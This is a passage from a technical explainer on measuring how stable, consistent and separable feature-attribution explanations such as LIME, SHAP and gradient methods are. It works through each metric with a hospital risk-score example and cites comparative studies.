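
### Choices that decide the score

Widening the radius can raise the two scores but not lower them, because it adds neighbours and removes none. When the radius grows from 0.1 to 0.5, the faulty explainer's maximum sensitivity rises from 0.283 to 0.362. The exact explainer's rises from 0.05 to 0.25, even though it makes no errors. A radius also means little unless the inputs share a scale. Some researchers let each input move independently by up to the radius, so for a patient with four inputs and a radius of 0.1, the furthest neighbour is at a distance of 0.2.

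The type of noise also matters. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes an earlier test of SHAP that shuffled values, inserted medians or added Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. Shuffling had the greatest effect, as expected, since it can change values by a large amount, such as giving a 25-year-old patient the age of an 80-year-old. Gawantka and colleagues define high stability in terms of minor variations in unimportant features. This avoids penalising an explainer for responding to changes in an important feature, but it requires knowing beforehand which features are unimportant.

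Artificial neighbours can describe patients who could not exist. Gaussian noise might turn a yes-or-no input such as "smoker" into 0.93, or raise a patient's weight without changing their BMI or height. The model was not trained on such cases and may behave erratically on them, so the score may reflect inputs that no real patient will have. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used only real cases as neighbours for COMPAS, a data set of categorical inputs about criminal defendants. They drew these neighbours from a test set of about 600 cases and call this a weaker notion of stability. It misses any bad explanation for inputs that lie between the recorded cases, and a rare kind of patient may have no neighbours within the radius.

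Another choice is whether the prediction must stay the same. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) counts only neighbours that the model assigns to the same class as the original input. The original Lipschitz formula has no such condition, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were thinking of changes too small to affect the prediction much. The far neighbour in the example scores exactly 0.75, just enough for the hospital to flag it. If its glucose were 0.49, Agarwal and colleagues' comparison would exclude it, and the near neighbour would determine both scores. The condition is also quite loose, since patients scoring 1.00 and 0.75 are in the same class.

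A stability score can report either the worst case or the average across neighbouring inputs. The two ratios in the example average 1.78, while the worst case is 2.83. The worst case is the natural choice for anyone worried about deception, because people can deliberately alter explanations by making small changes to the input. But the measured worst case depends on how thoroughly one searches. If one neighbour in a hundred gets a wildly different explanation, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including such a neighbour, and a sample of 200 has about an 87% chance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME and SHAP less stable than explainers that use the model's gradients (its slopes with respect to each input), even though they searched less thoroughly for bad neighbours when testing LIME and SHAP. The true gap is therefore probably wider than they measured.

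Finally, randomness in an explainer distorts the ratio at short distances. If two runs on the same patient typically differ by 0.02, this noise alone gives a ratio of 0.2 for a neighbour at distance 0.1 and 20 for a neighbour at distance 0.001. Fixing the random seed removes some of the noise, but without a fixed seed, a high Lipschitz estimate for LIME may have little to do with the input.

### When the model itself changes

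The main objection to measuring stability this way is that an explanation should change where the model changes. In the variant of the risk score that adds a further 0.20 when glucose and BMI are both at 1, a patient with every input at 1 scores 1.20, and the correct Shapley values are (0.60, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05). If BMI falls to 0.99, the bonus disappears, the score drops to 0.997, and the correct values become (0.50, 0.297, 0.15, 0.05). The explanation has moved 0.144 for an input change of 0.01, a ratio of 14.4. That is about five times worse than the faulty explainer's 2.83, even though both sets of Shapley values are correct.

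Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this problem themselves and think the answer depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model wants the explanation to reflect its every quirk, but someone who wants to understand the disease as well as the model should prefer explanations that focus on what the model uses consistently, and may even want the explainer to be more stable than the model.

To separate the two causes, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) bounds the change in the explanation by the product of the model's sensitivity to the input, the explainer's sensitivity to the model's output, and the size of the input change. In the bonus example, the model causes the instability, because the output moves 20.3 times as far as the input and the explanation moves only 0.71 times as far as the output. For the faulty explainer and its near neighbour, these factors are 0.5 and 5.7, so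 the explainer causes the instability.

Agarwal and colleagues build similar reasoning into their relative measures. All three start from the percentage change in each attribution, which makes explainers with different scales comparable. Relative input stability divides it by the percentage change in the inputs:

RIS(x) = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, c)

The divisions inside the bars are feature by feature, and c is a small floor that prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability (RRS) replaces the inputs x and x′ in the denominator with the model's internal representations of them, such as the activations in a hidden layer of a neural network. Relative output stability (ROS) uses the plain difference between the model's outputs, before the model converts them into a class:

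ROS(x) = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, c)

Despite the names, high scores mean low stability. The table below applies these formulas to single neighbours, with the risk score as the output. The last row shows an explainer that wrongly returns B when BMI falls to 0.99.

| Explainer and neighbour | Lipschitz ratio | RIS | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, original model, glucose 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
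| Faulty (B), original model, glucose 0.9 | 2.83 | 7.8 | 15.5 |
| Exact, model with bonus, BMI 0.99 | 14.4 | 30.7 | 1.5 |
| Faulty (B), model with bonus, BMI 0.99 | 31.6 | 55.9 | 2.8 |

Relative input stability does not resolve the objection, because it still gives the exact explainer a much worse score at the jump than the faulty explainer gets on the original model. Relative output stability does much better, with 1.5 for the exact explainer at the jump and 15.5 for the faulty one on the original model. Its weakness is that when the output changes a great deal, as in the last row, almost any change in the explanation gets a good score, including one that names the wrong main cause.

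The formula also fails when the model reaches the same output in a different way. For example, a model might give the higher of two inputs a weight of 0.6 and the lower a weight of 0.4. A patient with glucose at 0.80 and BMI at 0.79 scores 0.796, and so does a patient with the two values swapped. An explainer that correctly reports the weights for glucose and BMI gives (0.6, 0.4) for the first patient and (0.4, 0.6) for the second. Because the output is the same, the formula divides by its floor, and with a floor of 0.001 the score is about 600.

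Agarwal and colleagues designed relative representation stability for cases where a network activates different neurons to arrive at the same class. It may well work, but it needs access to the model's internals, and the result can depend on the layer chosen. They also prove that relative input stability cannot exceed a certain multiple of relative representation stability. In their tests, this limit was on average 233% above the measured relative input stability, so it is a poor substitute for measuring.

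The percentage changes also cause problems when attributions are at or near zero. If an attribution rises from 0.001 to 0.011, the relative change is 10, which far outweighs the 0.4 for a drop in glucose's attribution from 0.50 to 0.30. If the original attribution is exactly 0, which LIME often produces when the user limits the number of features, the fraction is undefined.

Another answer is to test how well the explanation approximates the model locally. *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes local surrogate stability, a measure from 2023 that treats the attributions as the slopes of a linear formula around the case. It penalises explanations that change when the model's behaviour does not. Because it measures behaviour by the output, the model with the switching weights would probably be a problem for this measure too.

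A researcher can also make the explainer itself more stable by smoothing. SmoothGrad does this by averaging the model's gradients over many noisy copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most the model's largest gradient divided by twice the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the standard deviation therefore halves this upper bound, so a good stability score may come partly from the chosen noise level.

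Smoothing does not always make explanations less faithful. Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity, which is how badly an explanation predicts the change in output after a substantial change in input. On images of handwritten digits, smoothing plain gradients cut their maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, the explanation with the lowest infidelity (0.04) had the highest maximum sensitivity (1.33). The most faithful explanation in a comparison can therefore be the least stable, although Yeh and colleagues had designed this one to minimise infidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the real tension is between fidelity at one point and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood. In the bonus example, smoothing would blend the explanations from the two sides of the jump, making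 the result slightly wrong for both patients.

### Stability within a predicted class

Honegger's version for classifiers, the clustering check mentioned earlier, groups explanations into as many clusters as there are classes instead of using neighbours. The score is the share of cases whose explanations fall in the cluster for their predicted class. A Jaccard index measures how well each class matches its cluster. ElShawi and colleagues used this version in their healthcare comparison.

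Honegger tried it on 218,115 records of industrial machines, which a model sorted into "no failure" and four types of failure. LIME passed in 99.92% of cases and SHAP in 99.85%, but these percentages mostly reflect "no failure", which was hundreds of times more common than any type of failure. SHAP had the higher Jaccard index for all four types of failure, the classes an engineer cares about most, with 1.00 against 0.91 on the fourth. The data set was too large for Honegger's preferred clustering method, so Honegger used a faster one that started from the average explanation of each predicted class. This starting point favours clusters that match the classes and probably raised the scores of both explainers.

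A high score on this test can conflict with stability in the ordinary sense. Consider three patients under the original risk score, with age and blood pressure at 1 throughout:

| Patient | Glucose | BMI | Risk | Flagged? | Exact explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | yes | (0.25, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) |
| Q | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.76 | yes | (0.50, 0.06, 0.15, 0.05) |
| R | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.74 | no | (0.24, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) |

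Patients P and R are almost identical, and their explanations are 0.01 apart, while those of P and Q are 0.35 apart. Yet the same-class test requires P to share a cluster with Q and not with R. An explainer could pass this test by exaggerating small differences at the threshold, which a Lipschitz estimate penalises.

For models that predict a number, Honegger compares distances instead. For each house in the Seattle price data, the thesis ranks the other houses by similarity, ranks their explanations by similarity, and computes Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. A house passes if the correlation is above 0. With LIME, 5,351 of the 5,355 houses pass, and with SHAP, all of them do. This lenient threshold hides a difference in the average correlation, which is 0.49 for LIME and 0.70 for SHAP.

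### Comparisons of explainers

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared six explainers on six image models. They took 100 ImageNet photographs, made 50 randomly altered copies of each by changing every value by up to 0.1, and recorded the worst copy. Five of the explainers belong to the family of Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual one. ERIG is the researchers' own addition to that family, and SmoothGrad is the sixth explainer. These are the results for one of the models, ResNet101:

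| Explainer | Maximum sensitivity | Local Lipschitz estimate | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 0.0000038 | 1.1 |
| Important Direction Gradient Integration | 0.0100 | 0.0004 | 18.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.1391 | 0.0062 | 102.3 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.1750 | 0.0078 | 12.5 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.3723 | 0.0166 | 88.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.6872 | 0.0307 | 30.3 |

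The first two columns contain the same information, because maximum sensitivity is about 22.4 times the Lipschitz estimate for every explainer, apart from rounding. When noise changes each of the roughly 150,000 values in a 224 × 224 colour image at random by up to 0.1, the total change almost always has a length of about 22.4. All neighbours are then almost equally far from the original image, so dividing by the distance rescales every score by about the same factor. Reporting both measures for randomly altered images therefore adds essentially no information beyond reporting one. The two measures can disagree about the medical example only because its neighbours lie at different distances.

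Relative input stability does add information, since SmoothGrad drops from third place to last and Integrated Gradients rises from last to fourth. ERIG leads on every measure, but its advantage over the runner-up shrinks from 116-fold on maximum sensitivity to 12-fold on relative input stability. Much of the 116-fold advantage comes from the small size of ERIG's attributions, since it uses positive weights to spread a fixed total over all the values in the image. Myana and colleagues' formula divides by the length of the whole explanation, while Agarwal and colleagues' goes feature by feature. Dividing by the whole length avoids the problem with attributions near zero but makes scores from the two papers incomparable.

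Agarwal and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about SmoothGrad. They compared six explainers and a random control on credit, bail and income data, with 100 cases per data set and 50 altered copies of each case. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average, by 12.7%, when they accounted for the model's internal representations. In Myana and colleagues' comparison, SmoothGrad's rank on relative input stability varied with the image model, from third to last. Stability seems to depend on the combination of explainer, model, data and formula, so a ranking from one study is a weak guide to the ranking in another.

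LIME and SHAP often do badly in such tests. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) applied them to the same neural network as DeepLIFT, an explainer that passes differences from a baseline back through the network's layers. On census income data, LIME scored 17.77 for robustness, SHAP 13.50 and DeepLIFT 85.03, where higher is better and anything below 50 counts as highly unstable. Differences between models cannot explain the gap, since all three explained the same network, but random sampling in LIME and SHAP may account for part of it.

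Gradient explainers can be unstable too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the model's probability for "bull mastiff" fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307. The gradient heat maps for the two versions were nevertheless very different. This difference may come from the model rather than the explainer, because a gradient is a slope, and a model's slope can change sharply while its output barely moves. Both heat maps may have been accurate, yet of little use for understanding why the model classified the dog as a bull mastiff.

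## Consistency: agreement between repeated runs, models and methods

Consistency is how little an explanation changes when the same explainer is run again on the same model and case. Any difference between runs comes from the explainer, whereas in a stability test the input changes, so a change in the explanation may be correct. Researchers also compare explanations across models and across explainers, where differences can have other causes.

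*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a lending model that was highly confident that an applicant was a bad credit risk. One SHAP run highlighted the applicant's savings, checking account and credit history, while another run of the same procedure highlighted a different set of features. The study found such differences in several data sets, with several kinds of model and sampling, even when the model's prediction was confident.

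### Why repeated runs differ

LIME draws a new random sample on every run, and if the user limits the number of features, a small difference between samples can change which features appear in the explanation. For example, when BMI and age are nearly tied for the last place, BMI may appear in one run and age in the next, although their estimates barely change.

Exact Shapley values do not vary between runs, but the number of feature groups to evaluate doubles with each added feature. According to *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, a study of LIME and Kernel SHAP, the official SHAP software evaluates 2F + 2,048 groups by default, where F is the number of features. This covers all the groups for up to 11 features. With more features, the software estimates the values from a sample of groups.

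One way to estimate a Shapley value is to add the inputs in random orders and average each one's contribution. In the variant of the risk score with a bonus of 0.20, glucose contributes 0.50 if it is added before BMI and 0.70 if it is added after, and the two are equally likely. An estimate from n random orders therefore has a standard deviation of 0.10/√n, which is 0.05 for four orders and 0.01 for a hundred. In the original risk score, glucose contributes 0.50 in every order, so the estimate never varies. Interactions between inputs therefore make sampled SHAP values vary between runs, and a model with many interactions needs more samples.

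*Beyond feature attribution* (2026) measured the effect of sample size on another explainer that relies on sampling. The standard deviation across trials was 40 to 60% of the mean with 10 samples. With 100 samples it was often below 10%, somewhat better than the 13 to 19% expected from the square-root rule alone. More samples make almost any such explainer more consistent but increase its running time.

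### Scores for repeated runs

Suppose LIME explains the patient with every input at 1 three times, with a limit of two features:

| Run | Glucose | BMI | Age | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.36 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.57 | – | 0.22 | – |

Five ways of scoring these runs give five different results:

| Indicator | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
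| Identity | every number, exactly | 0 |
| Reiteration similarity | the selected features, by Jaccard index | 0.56 |
| Variables stability index | the share of selected features in common | 0.67 |
| Average correlation | the values, with 0 for a missing feature | 0.73 |
| Top-feature agreement | the main cause | 1.00 |

Identity is the fraction of cases whose repeated explanations match exactly. It is easy to compute and understand, but a difference in the fourth decimal place lowers it as much as a reversed ranking does. LIME scores about 0 whether it uses 50 samples or five million, so identity cannot show whether a developer has made LIME more consistent. Even a deterministic explainer's results can differ slightly if a graphics processor adds the same numbers in a different order, so a small tolerance is sensible.

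*To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduced LEAF, a Python framework whose reiteration similarity measure averages the Jaccard index over all pairs of runs. Runs 1 and 2 select the same features and score 1. Each of them shares one feature with run 3, out of three across both runs, and scores 0.33, so the average is (1 + 0.33 + 0.33)/3 = 0.56. The measure ignores the numbers and the order, so runs 1 and 2 would still score 1 if run 2 had put BMI first.

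*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two indices. For each pair of feature lists, the variables stability index (VSI) divides the number of shared features by the number LIME may select, then averages the results over all pairs. When all lists have the same length, the VSI is never lower than reiteration similarity, which is why it is 0.67 here.

Their coefficients stability index (CSI) measures how closely the coefficients agree across runs. For each feature, it puts a 95% confidence interval around the coefficient from every run that selected the feature, and finds the share of pairs of intervals that overlap. The CSI is the average of these shares over the features. In the example, age appears in only one run, so it has no pair to compare. If every interval extends 0.03 either side of the coefficient, all the pairs overlap and the CSI is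 1. If the intervals extend only 0.015, the glucose intervals from runs 2 and 3 no longer overlap and the CSI falls to 0.83, although the coefficients are the same.

An explainer can have an almost perfect CSI even when its coefficients are too imprecise to use, because two correctly calculated 95% intervals for the same quantity overlap about 99% of the time, however wide they are. A high CSI therefore doesn't show that the coefficients are reliable, although Visani and colleagues write that it does. A low CSI is more informative, because it shows that the coefficients vary more than LIME's own error estimates allow.

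*BayLIME* (2020), which presents a Bayesian version of LIME, uses ranks instead. Its inconsistency index measures how much each feature's rank varies across the runs and gives more weight to the important features. A swap between two negligible features therefore has little effect on the index, unlike on Spearman's correlation.

A correlation between runs takes the values into account. One can average it over all pairs of runs, as in the table, or correlate each run with the mean of all runs. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* recommends the mean version for word-relevance explanations that change when a model is retrained with different randomness. This version handles relative differences between words better than a signal-to-noise ratio does, but misses absolute differences. With few runs, it also overstates agreement, because each run is part of the mean it is compared with.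 Four long lists of pure noise would each correlate at about 0.5 with their mean, but their average pairwise correlation would be about 0.

The coefficient of quartile variation (CQV) measures the spread of one feature's attributions:

CQV = (Q₃ − Q₁) / (Q₃ + Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the attributions lie. If five runs give glucose attributions of 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, the CQV is 0.04/1.00 = 0.04. If they give blood pressure attributions of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, the CQV is 0.04/0.10 = 0.40, because the same spread is larger relative to a small attribution. The CQV can miss an occasional extreme run, since it would not change if the highest glucose value were 5.4 instead of 0.54. It is also unreliable when a feature's attributions fall on both sides of zero. For example, quartiles of −0.10 and 0.12 give a CQV of 0.22/0.02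 = 11.

In 2025, Islam, Weber and colleagues introduced the CQV to XAI in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*. They computed it across similar flights in data on take-off delays, and checked whether a feature's attributions varied about as much as the feature itself. SHAP's attributions came closer to this than LIME's. Because they compared similar cases rather than repeated runs, their result does not show which explainer is more consistent in the sense used here.

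### The LEAF experiment

The most detailed test of reiteration similarity accompanied LEAF. Its opening example uses a random forest that predicts from ten features whether someone often consumes caffeine. LIME and SHAP each explained the prediction for one person 50 times, with 5,000 samples per explanation and a limit of four features. SHAP selected the same four features every time, for a perfect score of 1. LIME scored lower because its selection changed between runs.

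SHAP's perfect score is unsurprising, since ten features form only 1,024 groups and SHAP could evaluate them all. Its shortened explanation also came closer than LIME's to reproducing the model's output for that person (0.949 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect), but SHAP was much worse at imitating the model on nearby artificial cases (0.375 against 0.762). The second comparison favours LIME, because LIME optimises for imitating the model on nearby cases.

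The main experiment covered four data sets, six kinds of model and lists of four or eight features. For each combination, LIME and SHAP each explained 100 cases, 50 times per case. Three of the data sets had 15, 30 and 279 features, too many for SHAP to evaluate every group of features, and SHAP's selections also varied on these. On average, SHAP scored only slightly higher than LIME, and both had cases with very low scores. The study concludes that SHAP is not more stable than LIME in general, and that its advantage holds only for data with few features.

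LIME scored higher with longer lists on the caffeine model, but partly because long lists have to overlap. Two lists of eight features out of ten cannot score below 0.60, whereas two lists of four can score 0.

Neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers that separate the classes with a boundary) were the hardest models to explain consistently. Scores on heart-risk data tended to fall as the neural networks grew, though not steadily. Scores differed little between correctly and incorrectly classified cases, so a doctor can't assume that the explanation for a correct prediction is repeatable. *Beyond feature attribution*, by contrast, found exceptionally little variation for support vector machines and simple neural networks. The two studies used different explainers and data, so neither supports a general ranking of models.

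A later comparison is less favourable to LIME. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) explained the same cases repeatedly with LIME and SHAP and found that LIME's typical standard deviation was 2.5 to 4.6 times SHAP's. This need not contradict the earlier result, because standard deviation measures how much the numbers in the explanations vary, while reiteration similarity measures only which features appear.

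### Perfect consistency without correctness

A deterministic explainer gets a perfect score on all of these indicators, even if it always returns B, which has glucose and BMI in the wrong order. The test is therefore needed only when an explainer is nondeterministic, according to the online catalogue of metrics that DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, keeps alongside the review by Dembinsky and colleagues.

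Users can make LIME deterministic by fixing its random seed, the number from which the software generates its random sample. If the seed happens to produce run 3 in the example, every later run will also return glucose and age, and identity will rise from 0 to 1, although BMI contributes twice as much as age. Fixing the seed is still good practice because an auditor can then reproduce the explanation a patient received. But users have to vary the seed to find out how much the explanation depends on chance.

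*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* compared LIME's feature rankings before and after replacing numerical inputs with ranges, using the same seed for both. These rankings agreed more closely than rankings from two runs on unchanged data with different seeds. Using the same seed can therefore hide how much LIME's rankings vary between runs.

Even without a fixed seed, consistency is a weak sign of quality. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) built a system that withholds a prediction when its explanation is poor. In their simulations, an explanation counted as poor if it was in the least faithful tenth or the least consistent tenth, or if it contradicted what an expert would expect. On data about sleep and waking, a rule based on consistency alone scored 0.57 at separating good explanations from poor ones, where 0.5 is chance and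 1 is perfect, even though consistency was part of the definition. The full system, which combined several signals, scored 0.77.

Explanations written by language models have the same problem because these models usually choose each word at random from several likely ones. Setting that randomness to zero has the same effect as fixing a seed. Published measurements are scarce. Dembinsky and colleagues, who searched the literature in January 2025, assign only two of their 41 groups of metrics to consistency: one for repeated runs and one for changed settings. They consider both suitable for written explanations but found no reported use of either. Measures that count shared words miss paraphrases, so it would be fairer to match synonyms and then compare the factors that each text names.

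### Sensitivity to the explainer's settings

Besides the seed, an explanation depends on settings such as the number of samples, the baseline, the limit on features and LIME's kernel width, which determines how quickly the weight of an altered copy falls with its distance from the case. To test sensitivity to these settings, one explains the same case with different values and measures how similar the explanations are. DFKI notes that the same procedure can help to choose a setting, by changing it step by step until the explanations stop changing.

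Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested explainers of image classifiers and found many of them highly sensitive to common settings, sometimes even to the random seed. The usual accuracy scores, averaged over a data set, did not reveal this. An average can stay the same when some explanations get better and others get worse. Explanations changed less when the classifier had been trained to resist small changes in the pixels, so the sensitivity comes partly from the classifier.

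Visani and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a credit model built from Italian loan applications. They ran LIME ten times, with a limit of seven features, on one applicant whom the model had correctly rated a good payer. With one choice of kernel width and penalty, the explanations were consistent and gave the most weight to the applicant's credit score and lack of missed payments. With another, LIME gave a different explanation on every run. Their indices detected the difference, which a user who ran LIME only once would have missed.

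However, choosing settings for consistency alone would be a mistake, because the penalty that makes LIME's coefficients vary less also biases them towards zero. With a large enough penalty, every run returns almost nothing but zeros, and the runs agree perfectly. *OptiLIME* (2020) therefore seeks the highest consistency that still keeps LIME's linear formula close to the model, as measured by R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the formula reproduces. Visani and colleagues also warn that LIME's explanations can be the same on every run and still be far from the model.

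A method can give consistent explanations across runs and still be sensitive to other choices, such as how features are represented. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* replaced numbers with ranges and found that SHAP's explanations changed 3.0 to 14.1 times as much as LIME's on a normalised scale, although SHAP varied less between runs. The two methods' definitions may explain part of this gap. SHAP values must sum to the output minus the average output, so any change in the output has to appear in the attributions, whereas in LIME the constant term of the linear formula can absorb the change.

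### Agreement between models

Some researchers train several models on the same data and check whether one explainer's explanations of the same case agree across the models. DFKI reasons that an explanation which holds for several models is more likely to reflect a general pattern in the data than a quirk of one model.

The simplest version of the test measures the similarity of the explanations directly. Other versions are designed for counterfactuals, and check whether the suggested change also alters the second model's decision. The risk score shows why this matters. Suppose the hospital retrains its model and the weights of glucose and BMI change places:

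new risk = 0.30 × glucose + 0.50 × BMI + 0.15 × age + 0.05 × blood pressure

Under the old model, the patient with every input at 1 could avoid the flag by lowering glucose to 0.4. Under the new model, the same change gives a score of 0.82, and the hospital still flags the patient. Someone who had spent a year lowering their glucose because of the first explanation could reasonably complain.

The objection is that equally accurate models can use their inputs differently. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If glucose and BMI were equal in every patient the hospital had seen, the old and new models would give all those patients the same scores, and no test on the hospital's data could distinguish them. But for the patient with every input at 1, the exact explanation is A for the old model and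 B for the new one. B was an error in the earlier comparisons only because it described the wrong model.

A correct explainer therefore gives different explanations for the two models, and one that returned A for both would get a perfect consistency score despite being wrong about the second. DFKI accepts this objection and concludes that neither high nor low agreement between models necessarily reflects explanation quality.

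Even models with the same design can differ in this way. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed trained several versions of one neural network on chest X-rays, changing only training settings unrelated to the medical task. The explanations differed between versions. These settings can also affect a model's output, so the explanations may have reflected real differences between the versions.

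The value of agreement between models depends on the purpose of the explanation. A researcher studying a disease should be wary of a cause that appears in one model but not in another equally accurate one. A patient who asks why a hospital's model flagged them needs an explanation of that model, whether or not other models agree with it.

### Agreement between explainers

The last comparison keeps the case and the model fixed and changes the explainer. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared most about which features ranked highest, then about the direction of the features' effects and their order. All but one thought the sizes of the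 numbers were not comparable between explainers.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four consider only the top k features, and the other two consider any set of features the user chooses. The table applies them to explanations A and B, with k = 2 for the first four and all four inputs for the others. The last column gives the average score that two random explanations would get with k = 5 and seven features in total, the values used in one of the experiments.

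| Measure | What it counts | A against B | Random, top 5 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | shared features | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | shared features in the same place | 0 | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | shared features with the same sign | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | same feature, place and sign | 0 | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's ρ | 0.80 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 0.83 | 0.50 |

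Explanation C agrees perfectly with A on all six, although it exaggerates glucose, because the measures follow the interviewees in ignoring sizes.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient explainers. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, they explained a neural network with seven features. Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures, but the table shows that random explanations would produce the same pattern. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers, the rank correlation was negative for some defendants. Random sampling is unlikely to be the main cause of this disagreement, because the researchers used either enough samples for the explanations to settle or far more than earlier work recommended.

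Rank agreement fell as the lists grew longer. For random rankings, it would stay at one in seven at any length, so the fall suggests that the explainers agreed more about the top features than about the rest. Disagreement was stronger on credit data with 20 features, and even stronger on news articles, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs.

LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both worked with patches of the image rather than single pixels, agreed well on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient explainers that score every pixel, had a correlation of only 0.001. The size of the image regions being scored may therefore matter as much as the choice of explainer.

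The gradient explainers also formed two groups on COMPAS. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but explainers from different groups disagreed strongly. This is probably because the first group measures how fast the output would change with each input, while the second estimates how much each input has contributed. For a patient with glucose at 0.2 and every other input at 1, the slopes are the weights, (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), and the contributions are (0.10, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). Both lists are correct, but glucose comes first in one and third in the other, and their Spearman correlation is only 0.40.

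LIME and SHAP differ in a similar way. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* points out that LIME looks for features that change the output when they vary near the case, while SHAP compares the case with background values. In the flight-delay study, Islam and colleagues compared both with a reference explanation built from the model's own importance values. SHAP had the same top five features as the reference, and LIME shared three of those five with both. One should check whether the explainers were meant to measure the same thing before treating such a difference as an error.

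Practitioners rarely have a good way to make that check. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the COMPAS model, and participants saw at least some disagreement in nearly all the pairs. They also asked participants how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, participants either described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite explainer, or said they did not know.

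Agreement between explainers is stronger evidence that an explanation is right when their errors are more independent. Suppose two explainers each identify the main cause among the four medical inputs correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other three inputs. They will both be right 49% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 3% of the time, so when they agree they are right in 94% of cases. If they always make the same errors, their agreement adds no evidence and the figure stays at 70%. LIME and Kernel SHAP both alter the input and fit a linear formula to the results, and SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, so such pairs probably share many of their errors.

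Developers can also train a model so that its explainers agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a training method that lets developers control how much the explainers disagree. This may be useful if it leads to models that are easier to explain, but the explainers' agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

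## Separability and fidelity: does the explanation depend on the case and the model

Similarity, stability and consistency give higher scores to explanations that stay the same, but none of them measures whether explanations differ when they should. An explainer that returns (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for every patient therefore gets perfect scores on all three. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation always minimises maximum sensitivity, even if the constant is nonsensical.

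### Separability

Honegger writes the separability requirement, that different cases get different explanations, as

d(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≠ 0 ⟹ d(eᵢ, eⱼ) > 0

where xᵢ and xⱼ are two cases, eᵢ and eⱼ are their explanations, and d is a distance. The score is the fraction of pairs of different cases that satisfy this, so the constant explainer scores 0.

Counting pairs makes the score look very good. LIME failed 134 of more than 28 million comparisons between houses, for a score of 99.9995%. But these comparisons count every pair twice, so 67 pairs failed, involving as many as 134 of the 5,355 houses. As a share of houses, the score could be as low as 97.5%. For the industrial machines, Honegger counted duplicate explanations instead of pairs. LIME produced 22,163 duplicates among 218,115 explanations (10.2%), and SHAP produced 312 (0.1%). LIME's result is puzzling, because LIME never gave the same explanation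 twice for a single machine record. Perhaps the settings differed between the two tests.

Some correct explanations fail the separability test. If two patients differ only in their room number, and the model ignores room numbers, their explanations should be identical. Honegger therefore assumes that the model has no unnecessary inputs. Even then, an explainer that reports the slopes of the risk score gets a score of 0, because it correctly returns (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) for every patient.

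A method can also easily pass the test with wrong explanations. Explanations made of four random numbers would almost never repeat, so they would score 1, and LIME's first place in the healthcare comparisons may partly reflect such noise. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a survey of attribution methods, describes the same variability in LIME, which may give very different explanations for patients with similar patterns.

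Pure noise would fail on stability and consistency, but an explainer can pass all the tests without ever running the model. Suppose it gives each input an attribution of 0.25 plus a thousandth of that input's value. Different patients always get different explanations, and repeated runs agree exactly. The local Lipschitz estimate is 0.001, far better than the exact explainer's 0.50. Yet the explainer would return the same attributions if the hospital replaced the risk score with random numbers.

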